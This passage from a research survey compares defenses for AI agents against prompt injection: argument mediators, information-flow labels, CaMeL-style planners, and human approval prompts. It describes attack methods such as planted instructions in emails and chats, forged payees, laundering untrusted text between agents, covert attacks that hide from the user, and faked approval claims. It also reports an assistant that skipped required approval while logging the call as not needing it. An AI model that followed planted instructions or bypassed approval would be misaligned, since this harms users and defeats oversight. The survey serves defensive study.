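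ToolFence compares rules with a judge more directly. On a different benchmark, Li and colleagues had a model judge every call, which left an attack success rate of 7.0% and made runs take 3.6 times as long as undefended ones. With ToolFence, the rate was 5.1% and runs took 1.8 times as long as undefended ones, because software handled most calls without consulting the judge. Removing ToolFence's checks on argument values raised attack success to 24.0%. Removing the judge hardly changed security, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

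The near-zero attack success rates on AgentDojo do not hold for longer attacks. Li and colleagues also used AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads planted text across several records so that a harmful action looks like a normal later step. With Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time against ToolFence and 38.1% against AttriGuard, compared with 76.3% without a defense. ToolFence's judge sometimes approved overly broad permissions because the planted records made them seem necessary.

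AttriGuard was also tested against attackers who knew how it worked. In each of 61 AgentDojo cases, an automated attacker could make up to 200 attempts, adjusting the text after every failure. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. PromptArmor, a defense that removes planted instructions before the agent reads them, blocked every ordinary attack on Gemini in the same cases but failed in 29.5% of cases under this test.

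All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more information, and the agent could treat the visit as part of its research. The call survived the second run because it was a plausible way to help the user. IntentFlow's rule would be stricter if the web address counted as authority-bearing, since the user had not named it. But that would also make it hard for an agent to follow useful links during ordinary research.

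AttriGuard's effect on useful work also varies more than the time it adds. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can require up to 18 tool calls, benign task success with Llama 3.3 70B fell by roughly 20%. Every call in such a task must pass a separate comparison, so small differences between the two runs have more chances to cause a false block.

### Harmful content for an authorized recipient

Even if a mediator verifies that the Q3 summary is going to the manager, an attacker can still influence its content. Planted text might add a false figure or a link to a fake login page. The manager may trust the message because it comes from the user's account.

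This explains the 24 content attacks that succeeded against IntentFlow. Eight changed an email subject, eight an event description and eight the contents of a file. IntentFlow blocked another eight that tried to change the date of an event, because a date can be compared with the request. In a separate test with attacks designed around IntentFlow's weaknesses, an attacker's address or instruction passed when it was hidden in a content field.

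The user usually hasn't written the text that the agent sends, so there is no authorized version to compare it with. ToolFence lets the agent choose arguments that do not affect authority. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that makes an agent favour one seller's product over other valid choices. AttriGuard covers changes to the content of a permitted call, but its rewriting is supposed to preserve factual information, so it could leave a false sales figure unchanged.

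A mediator could treat web addresses and bank account numbers in the body of a message as authority-bearing, extracting them and checking them as strictly as it checks the recipient. This might catch the fake login link, but someone would still need to compare the false sales figure with the company's accounts.

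## Tracking where each value came from

The mediators that check arguments mostly take a finished tool call and look for the source of each value. Information-flow control instead records the source when the data arrives. Software labels each piece of data, passes the label on whenever the agent copies or combines the data, and checks the labels before a tool runs. Computer scientists developed the technique in the 1970s to control how secrets move through programs, and several groups have since adapted it to agents.

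### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A trust label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and a reader label lists the people who may receive it. A value computed from several others gets its labels by two rules:

- It is trusted only if every input is trusted.
- Its permitted readers are the people who may read every input.

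Suppose an agent writes a summary from a report that Ana, Ben and Chloe may read and an email that Ben, Chloe and Dev may read. Only Ben and Chloe may read the summary. If the email came from a stranger, the summary is also untrusted, even if nearly all of it came from the report.

When a value z is derived from x and y, its label ℓ(z) is usually written ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y). The join, ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both ℓ(x) and ℓ(y).

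Language models make these rules more restrictive. The system cannot easily determine which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so it gives the output the combined label of the whole context. For example, once the model has read an email from a stranger, the system labels everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted.

A policy compares the labels with what each tool requires. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, two policies cover most practical cases:

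- **Trusted action:** the decision to make the call, and any argument that needs protection, must come from trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be among its permitted readers.

They let a tool that sends data satisfy either policy, because a user may deliberately share a private file with someone new.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One email contains an instruction to send private mail to an attacker. The trusted-action policy blocks the message to the attacker, but used alone, it also blocks the summary, because the same model has read the same emails. The labels show only that an outsider could have influenced a call.

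### Two models and an interpreter

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") avoids much of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. A planner model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It does not read any untrusted tool results.
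2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables.
3. If the plan needs a detail from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, called the quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy function that checks the arguments' labels and allows or denies the call.

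The planner has to write code that handles what each tool returns before seeing any of it. Developers therefore need to document the exact format of every tool's output, which ordinary agents can usually work out from the output itself.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting protection control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the actions in its plan, and the plan depends only on trusted information. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the agent won't do it, because the plan has no step for that.

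Separating the models does not protect the values that the program passes to its tools. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. An attacker who can post in the channel could give their own address as Bob's. The program would then run as written and send the note to the attacker.

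The labels can prevent this. The address came from an untrusted channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would deny the call. Without policies, CaMeL let through a quarter of the data injections in Choi and colleagues' tests.

### Paying the plumber's invoice

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Pay the plumber's invoice in my latest email." The planner writes a short program before anything opens the email.

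| Step in the program | Result | Trust label |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | The whole message | Untrusted |
| Have the quarantined model find the account number | An account number | Untrusted |
| Have the quarantined model find the amount | A sum of money | Untrusted |
| Pay that amount to that account | One payment | Trusted decision, untrusted arguments |

The email can't add a second payment or make the agent send anything else. But the account number has to come from the email because the user didn't supply one. A genuine invoice and a forged one get the same labels, so the operator must choose a policy for untrusted account numbers.

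**Refuse the payment.** Nikolaou and colleagues express a rule of this kind as a formula:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path through the plan", and "tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. Under this rule, the agent never pays an invoice from an email, whether forged or genuine, so the user has to make all such payments by hand.

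The interpreter can hold the call, show the user the account number and amount, and ask whether to proceed. This interrupts the user for each invoice, and few people could recognise their plumber's account number.

Kolluri and colleagues distinguish approving a call from endorsing data. If a user endorses an email, the system relabels it as trusted, and later calls based on it need no approval. For an email that lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. For an email that requests a single payment, endorsement would not reduce the number of user decisions, and it would be riskier than approving the call, because the planner could then read the whole email and treat any planted instruction as trusted.

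With a **verified payee list**, the policy can accept an untrusted account number if it matches an entry that the user or employer has checked. Payments to a known plumber then go through without interruption. However, somebody has to maintain the list, and if the plumber is new or has really changed bank details, the policy would still have to refuse the payment or ask the user.

Checking only that the payee is on the list also isn't enough, because a forged invoice could direct the money to a different payee on the list. The plan is safer if it looks up the plumber's account on the list and takes only the amount from the email.

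| Policy | Forged account number | Genuine invoice, known plumber | Genuine invoice, new plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ask | Blocked if the user notices | Paid after approval | Paid after approval |
| Verified payee list | Blocked, unless it belongs to another listed payee | Paid | Blocked or referred to the user |

The payee list doesn't protect against an inflated amount. A spending limit would reduce the possible loss, but the labels can't show how much the plumber is owed.

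### FIDES and limited answers

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses the same labels more flexibly. Its planner chooses one action at a time, like an ordinary agent, instead of writing the whole program in advance. If a tool result has a stricter label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees all other results directly.

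Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the planner never has to open a variable to complete it. Sending the top three emails to a colleague on Slack is an example, because the agent makes the same two calls whatever the emails contain. A request to complete today's items on a to-do list is data-dependent, because the planner can't choose its next call until it reads the items.

For a data-dependent task, the planner can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and policies may block its later calls. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the contents and restrict the format of the answer. FIDES ranks formats by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy might accept an untrusted yes or no because the attacker controls only one bit, although that bit can still matter if the question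 is whether someone approved an invoice.

The same idea could strengthen the payee list. The quarantined model would choose a name from the list, and ordinary software would look up that payee's account. Planted text might make the model choose the wrong payee, but it could not introduce a new account number.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded against all the planners tested, including FIDES, when policy checks were turned off, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself.

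With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With policies turned off, it completed 6.3% fewer, which is roughly how much the extra complexity reduces task completion.

FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but it does not prevent an observer from inferring private information from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if an agent emails a bank only when an account is overdrawn, sending the email reveals the overdraft even if the text doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues left this gap deliberately, because closing it would require forbidding nearly all public actions once an agent had read anything private.

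### Lost tasks and saved approvals

Kolluri and colleagues report that strict policies of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair because, in practice, an agent without such policies often needs a person to approve every consequential action, so they also measure how many tasks an agent completes without human approval. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini model.

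| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that needs approval for every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels and policies | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by telling the planner which policies apply to each tool and requiring it to explain why it needs to open a variable. With o4-mini and approvals available, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES, but needed about half as many approvals.

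These runs contained no attacks, and the team assumed a person would approve every call needed to complete the task. The results therefore measure the burden on the user, but not how well people detect harmful requests.

The team also tested PRUDENTIA as a browser agent on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Software replaced all text from site users with variables before the planner received the page. No attack succeeded and the agent never needed approval, whereas attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of trials, depending on the model and site. Replacing the text should also keep Choi and colleagues' false "Read More" button away from the planner, because the button was part of a customer's review. But the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read what other people have written.

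Completion rates do not reflect the extra model calls and delay that Tallam and Miller (2025) describe in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a critique from the security company SentinelAI. They write that using two models "effectively doubles" the number of model calls and that, at one to two seconds per call, processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They did not measure this. An ordinary agent also calls its model after each tool result, so the difference depends on the task.

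They suggest reusing plans for common requests, extracting data from structured files with ordinary software, and processing many documents in one model call. They claim the first two measures can halve the delay, citing internal tests but giving no details of them. The third weakens security, because planted text in one receipt could then alter the values extracted from the others.

Their concern about maintenance is easier to accept. Each tool has its own policy function, so a company with hundreds of APIs could end up with inconsistent or duplicated rules. They propose a central set of rules with three levels of risk. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, while sending email or money would need full checks and multi-factor approval. This would reduce interruptions for routine work, but the plumber's invoice would be in the strictest category.

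Tallam and Miller also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt, even though an attacker may have persuaded the user to paste it, and doesn't inspect the final answer. Data can also leak without any labelled value reaching a tool. If a program fetches a web page a secret number of times, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. These objections follow from CaMeL's design, but Tallam and Miller's figures deserve less confidence. For instance, they cite an unrelated paper for their claim that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks.

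### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies only when the program reaches a tool call. If the last step breaks a rule, the agent has already spent time and money on the earlier steps and may have made changes that somebody must undo. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any step runs.

CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every path that execution could take and marks which arguments come from untrusted sources. A program called a model checker then checks each path for rule violations. If it finds one, the planner receives a description of the problem and can try to write a better plan. Under the refusal rule above, CaMeLoT would check the plan to pay the plumber and reject it before opening the email.

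The map treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan. It also can't determine facts known only while the plan runs, such as who currently has access to a file. Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies fully in advance and left the others to CaMeL.

They then compared the two systems on all 97 AgentDojo user tasks, without attacks, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

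| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed under both | 42 |
| Allowed by both, but the plan did not achieve the task | 22 |
| Blocked by both | 17 |
| Completed only with CaMeLoT | 9 |
| Completed only with CaMeL | 7 |

There were no attacks, so all 17 blocked tasks were false blocks. Six of them were among the 16 banking tasks, where an agent often has to take payment details from a file. The team let CaMeLoT request a better plan only to remove unsupported code, so some tasks might have succeeded if it could have requested one for other reasons too. The 22 failed plans are a separate problem, and Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger models to write better plans.

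CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of actions. One example rule requires an agent that handles security alerts to request approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. Another requires the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time and can't naturally express a requirement that something happen later.

In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows that CaMeLoT covers rules CaMeL can't, but it doesn't measure how often either system would catch real attacks.

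### When one agent instructs another

Many systems use a coordinating agent that delegates work to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. They demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents and a request to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants.

1. The coordinator asked a database agent for the applicants' details. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.
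2. The coordinator's program had its quarantined model summarise the result. Neither the coordinator's planner nor the database agent's planner read the planted text.
3. The program inserted the summary into a written request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the entire request as its user's words. Its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

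The untrusted text became trusted by passing from one agent to another, which the team calls boundary laundering. They prove that if agents can freely pass tool results to one another, control-flow integrity fails in any such system with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL divides each request into two parts. The first is a message that the receiving planner reads, which must not depend on any tool result. The second contains everything derived from tool results, passed as variables with their labels intact. The planner can use these variables in a program without reading them.

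Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, running 949 attack trials per model in each configuration. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might still be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

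In tests on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for those two models.

All of these tests ran without policies on the values passed to tools. The results therefore leave out tasks that such policies would block, and the zero attack rate does not show that multi-CaMeL would stop a forged account number. A flaw in the interpreter could also weaken the protection. If untrusted data determines which branch of a program runs, a variable set in that branch may keep a trusted label.

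### How labels spread through a system

When agents keep in memory what they have read, their labels can only become stricter, a problem researchers call label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how much label creep better system design could prevent.

They simulated the spread of labels without running any language models. Each simulated task consisted of tool calls that depended on one another's results, divided among several agents. Certain calls introduced sensitive data, and any agent that received or passed on that data became sensitive too. The team measured lost utility as:

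L = sensitive tool calls ÷ all tool calls

A call counts as sensitive if it introduces sensitive data or runs after its agent has already received some. L is the share of calls that a policy might restrict, so it doesn't measure how often tasks fail.

To isolate the effect of the system's layout, the team subtracted the loss in an ideal layout, where agents communicate directly whenever a task requires it and have no other connections. For five agents carrying out tasks with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points when all messages passed through a central coordinator, 4 in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring. There was no excess loss when every agent was connected directly to every other.

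Across the nine fixed layouts, the loss tended to be lower when more of the possible connections were present, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Direct connections keep sensitive data away from agents that would only pass it on.

Using more agents also reduced the loss, but in a fully connected system the number of connections to monitor grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Assigning sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. For example, a company could have one agent handle all its banking data.

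Even the ideal layout lost utility, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels. The payee list does this on a small scale by letting a payment use an account number that would otherwise be too untrusted. The simulation may exaggerate the problem for systems like multi-CaMeL, because it assumes that an agent can't pass data on without being affected by it. A planner that handles only variable names avoids much of that effect.

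### Tasks that resist a fixed plan

Most task failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests occurred because the planner produced a fixed program before the tools had returned any results, and the program couldn't add a step that turned out to be necessary.

When a database had no records for the requested machine or dates, an agent sometimes returned records for similar ones, and the coordinator's program used them without checking. An ordinary agent might have noticed the mismatch when it read the agent's answer.

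Planning is especially hard in open-ended browsing because a page may show a login screen, an unexpected form or no results. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that never receives the screen and prepares for these possibilities by writing many branches in advance. At each decision point, the program checks a condition on the screen, such as whether a login form is present, and chooses a branch.

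An attacker still can't add a new action to this plan but may be able to influence which branch runs. For example, a fake button could cause the screen-reading model to report wrongly that a condition is true. The program would then follow a dangerous branch that the planner had written for a different situation. The developers call this branch steering and tested redundant checks as a partial defense.

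Adding branches lets the agent complete more tasks but gives an attacker more paths to choose from. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, which checks the web requests and MCP calls that result from the agent's actions. A list of approved operations for a website lets COBRA distinguish between two actions on the same site, which a list of permitted sites cannot do. COBRA does not yet have a way to check a security-critical value that never appears in a request, or a way for a planner that can't read the screen to recover from an unexpected page.

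*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed plan and lets the agent choose each action as it goes. In its main example, a user wants to buy a shirt again, and the agent has to search the user's email for a code to complete the purchase. An advertisement in the mailbox contains an instruction to buy diet pills too. The calls to buy the shirt and the pills look alike, but the shirt's product number came from the user's order history and the pills' number came from the advertisement.

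The team argues that a plan made in advance can't distinguish the two purchases. This seems too strong, because a CaMeL program that buys only the item found in the order history would have no step for buying pills. A more serious problem is that the planner might not anticipate needing a code. A shop's request for a one-time code also caused one of the fixed plans in the GAAP tests to fail.

The system records prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs as rows in database tables and tracks which rows contributed to each new call. A policy can require the product number in a purchase to come from the matching row of the order history. If a call breaks the policy, the agent receives an explanation and the names of acceptable sources, then tries again. The agent can therefore respond to new information while ordinary software enforces the rule.

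Across four benchmarks, this approach reduced attack success from 30–74% to 0.2–14% and raised task success by up to 12.7%. A language model proposed a policy for each task from the user's prompt and the tool descriptions, and people checked the policies by hand. The results may be worse without that check. A policy also needs a trustworthy record to compare with, so an agent paying a new plumber would still have only the email to rely on.

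## Asking the user to approve actions

When an agent has to pay a new plumber and its only information comes from an email, a mediator can hold the payment and ask the user. IntentFlow does this through its "confirm" decision, and PRUDENTIA and GAAP also refer some calls to the user. The published results for these systems mostly assume that the user answers correctly.

### LivePI's attacks on OpenClaw

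Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested a defense that can refer tool calls to a person. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run with access to their own files and accounts, on a virtual machine and connected it to test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It could also reach web pages, local files, code repositories and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Because these services were live, the team could check whether an email had gone out or money had moved.

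The attacks came through seven entry points: group chats on the three chat services, email, a local document, an online tutorial and a public code repository. Each attack had one of five goals:

- find wallet files and email the findings to an outsider
- switch off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download and run a script
- send an outsider a summary of the user's recent mail
- transfer cryptocurrency.

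The benchmark has 169 cases because not every technique suits every entry point. The team ran them on five models. An attack counted as successful if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged this, and the team also checked evidence such as sent mail and transaction records. The table gives attack success rates without the defense, with the number of cases in brackets.

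| Model | Group chats (15) | Email (50) | Local document (50) | Code repository (4) | Online tutorial (50) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

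The group-chat attacks always worked, partly because OpenClaw gave every group message the same "user" label as the owner's requests, while it marked email and web pages as tool results. By default, any member of the group could address the agent. If the agent asked for approval in such a chat, another member's reply could be taken for the owner's unless software checked who sent it.

In the document attacks, the user asked the agent to complete every item on a to-do list. The attacker had added an item to the list, so the planted text looked like part of the assigned work. The repository attacks needed no instructions to the model, because the harmful code ran when the agent imported the package. The rates are imprecise because there were only four cases per model.

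### LivePI's defense and its missing reviewer

The defense has two layers. The first searches text for patterns typical of injections before the model reads it. The second checks each proposed tool call against fixed rules that cover the tool, its arguments, the estimated cost and whether the session has already accessed sensitive data. Each rule can allow the call, send it to a person for review or block it, and the strictest decision applies.

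Zhao and colleagues tested the defense only with GPT-5.3-Codex, where it reduced attack success across all connectors from 27.2% to zero. They do not report separate figures for each connector. Before the test, they had written seven extra rules for the test environment, covering wallet files, firewall settings, email and similar resources. These rules closely match the attackers' goals, and they warn that the result does not show general protection.

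The paper describes no human reviewer. It counts an attack as intercepted if the mediator blocked the call or sent it for review, and it doesn't give separate counts for the two. The zero figure therefore depends on a reviewer refusing every harmful request.

The team measured interruptions by running 123 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, PinchBench. The defense sent eight of the 899 tool calls for review and blocked one, a combined rate of 1%. The team expects higher rates where more tools fall under the custom rules. One rule covers reading, searching and sending email, so an assistant that mainly handles mail could trigger it constantly. The results don't include how many tasks the agent completed with the defense on.

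### What an approval request should show

A user can refuse a harmful call only if the request reveals the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Claude in Chrome's confirmation before a click was also uninformative because it didn't identify the button.

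Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to the day's mail, and a message from a stranger requests a copy of a contract. The table compares two invented approval requests for the reply.

| Information | Poor request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Use the email tool | Send one email with one attachment |
| Target | Not shown | The full address, with a note that it is outside the company and new to this mailbox |
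| Source of each value | Not shown | The address comes from a message received today, and the attachment comes from the user's contracts folder |
| What the user can't undo | Not shown | Nobody can recall the attachment after the email leaves |

Software should fill in the details of an approval request from the call's arguments, provenance records and the mail service. If the model writes them, planted text can influence what the user sees, as it did when Claude Code's approval screen displayed a forged claim about a maintainer. Some of LivePI's attacks included false claims that reviewers had already approved the action, or that the user had approved it before the session restarted. The record of past approvals must therefore also stay outside the model's context.

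A request to run a script can't always be this precise. The approval screen could instead show the limits the sandbox will enforce, such as which folders the script can read and which servers it can contact.

### Permissions from interface to enforcement

Many systems let users make some of these decisions in advance. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that support different permissions for different users, and tried out five commercial agents. They divided the process into three stages:

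1. **Specification:** the user states a policy, for example by choosing "always", "once" or "never", or by writing a rule in ordinary language.
2. **Derivation:** the system turns the user's choice into an internal rule. Some systems use it exactly as given, while others have a model interpret it or predict what the user wants.
3. **Enforcement:** fixed code, a model or the user decides during the task whether an action breaks the rule.

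A mistake at any stage can change what the agent may do. If a user writes "don't share my health information", a model might derive a rule that covers medical files but not hospital appointments in the calendar. Enforcing that rule perfectly would still leave the appointments unprotected.

Of the 21 systems, 12 tried to reduce the user's effort, 11 used formally defined policies and 12 had predictable enforcement that did not depend on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

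Three of the research systems relied on the user to judge actions during a task, compared with four of the five commercial agents. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission and offered no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it controlled and used Gmail there without asking.

The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval", and its log marked the call as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but the only stricter setting blocked the tool entirely. Codex also offered automatic review, but it was off by default and the user could see when it was on.

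These tests were a snapshot of products that change often, and the companies do not publish their enforcement code. The results still show that a permission setting's label is weak evidence of how the agent behaves.

### How many requests contain an attack

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention after many requests. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 400 tool calls a day and its mediator flags 5% of them, so the user receives 20 requests a day, or 600 in a 30-day month. If one real attack occurs each month and the mediator flags it, the user has to find one harmful request among 600. Reviewing all 600 at ten seconds each takes 100 minutes.

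Asking the user about every call would produce 12,000 requests a month. Flagging 1%, as in LivePI's test on ordinary tasks, would reduce that to 120, but this helps only if the flagged calls still include the attack.

In the 5% example, a user who checks everything perfectly approves 599 of 600 requests, or 99.8%. A high approval rate therefore does not by itself show that people are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that manual review can become habitual. Careful users could produce the same figure if the agent mostly proposes safe commands.

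A user who repeatedly approves an action may not want it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver work. A system that learns new permissions from these approvals could keep allowing actions that the user approved only for those reasons.

### Experiments with harmful or unrequested actions

Researchers can measure how much attention users pay to approval prompts by including actions the users should refuse. Anthropic did this with Claude Code, according to the software blog Hyrax. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

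Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default for several Claude Code plans. The company has a commercial interest in that change because fewer interruptions let its agent work longer.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, including email, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. There was no outside attacker.

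One group approved or refused every action. A model decided in advance which actions needed the second group's approval. People in the third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Group | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
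|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 40.3% |
| Automated review first | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 60.4% |

Standing rules gave less protection mainly because people rarely used them to decide on actions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 such actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People who set rules averaged 129 seconds, including the time spent setting them, compared with 142 for people who approved every action, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

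The requests described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, so technical wording can't explain the approvals. Some of the extra actions may have been welcome. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it publicly announce their trip. Still, 35% let it read private messages it didn't need for the task. The simulation had no real consequences, which may have made people less careful.

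The group with automated review resembles LivePI's arrangement, because the model had referred all seven unrequested actions to a person. If LivePI's defense had sent a reviewer all 46 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex without the defense, and the reviewer had approved 46% of them, about 21 would have succeeded, or 12% of the 169 cases. At the approval rate in Anthropic's test, about 40 would have succeeded, or 24%. These figures are only illustrative. The rules may have blocked many of the attacks without a reviewer, and an unauthorized transfer is more alarming than travel insurance.

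### Whether the user notices afterwards

A user who never receives a request, or approves it too quickly, might still notice the attack in the agent's final answer. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often that answer reveals a successful injection. They call an attack overt if the answer discloses it and covert if it does not. The total attack success rate is therefore:

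attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

The team first examined 2,087 successful attacks of existing types. An agent's final answer tends to describe the last thing it did. The agent had returned to the user's task before answering in 67.7% of the attacks that stayed hidden, and had stopped right after the planted action in 70.9% of those its answer disclosed. The team then designed an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task.

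The tests covered four models and used 949 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. The table also gives results with Task Shield, which uses a second model to judge whether each call serves the user's request. The hidden shares are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Share of successes hidden | Attack success, Task Shield | Share of successes hidden |
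|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 65% | 11.2% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 73% | 5.2% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 47% | 4.0% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 80% | 20.2% | 89% |

Task Shield stopped most of the attacks, but a smaller share of those that got through was disclosed in the final answer. A company that relied on users to report suspicious answers would miss most of these successful attacks.

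GPT-4o judged whether each answer disclosed the attack. On a sample of 500, it classified 198 as covert and human annotators classified 201, so the labels seem reliable. But the study didn't test users, and a person could easily overlook a disclosure in a long answer. A user might also notice a covert attack because the original task had failed. Qwen3-235B completed 89.7% of tasks without the attack but only 35.1% with it.

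Visible failure seems to make people look more closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but when the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained confident. The participants were reviewing code, not looking for attacks, but a covert injection that lets the agent finish the user's task gives the user just as little reason to investigate.

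The harness could use its log of tool calls to add a list of completed actions to every answer. The user would then see a payment that the model's answer left out, but only after the agent had made it.

### When the user's decision adds information

Approval is most useful when an action is irreversible and depends on something only the user knows. For example, a user can telephone a new plumber to confirm an account number, which cannot be confirmed from a provenance label. Users can also distinguish somewhat between necessary and unrequested actions. In Yan's group that had to review every action, 94.1% of the necessary actions went ahead, compared with 40.3% of the unrequested ones. For a large payment or a permanent deletion, even an imperfect extra check may be worth a short delay.

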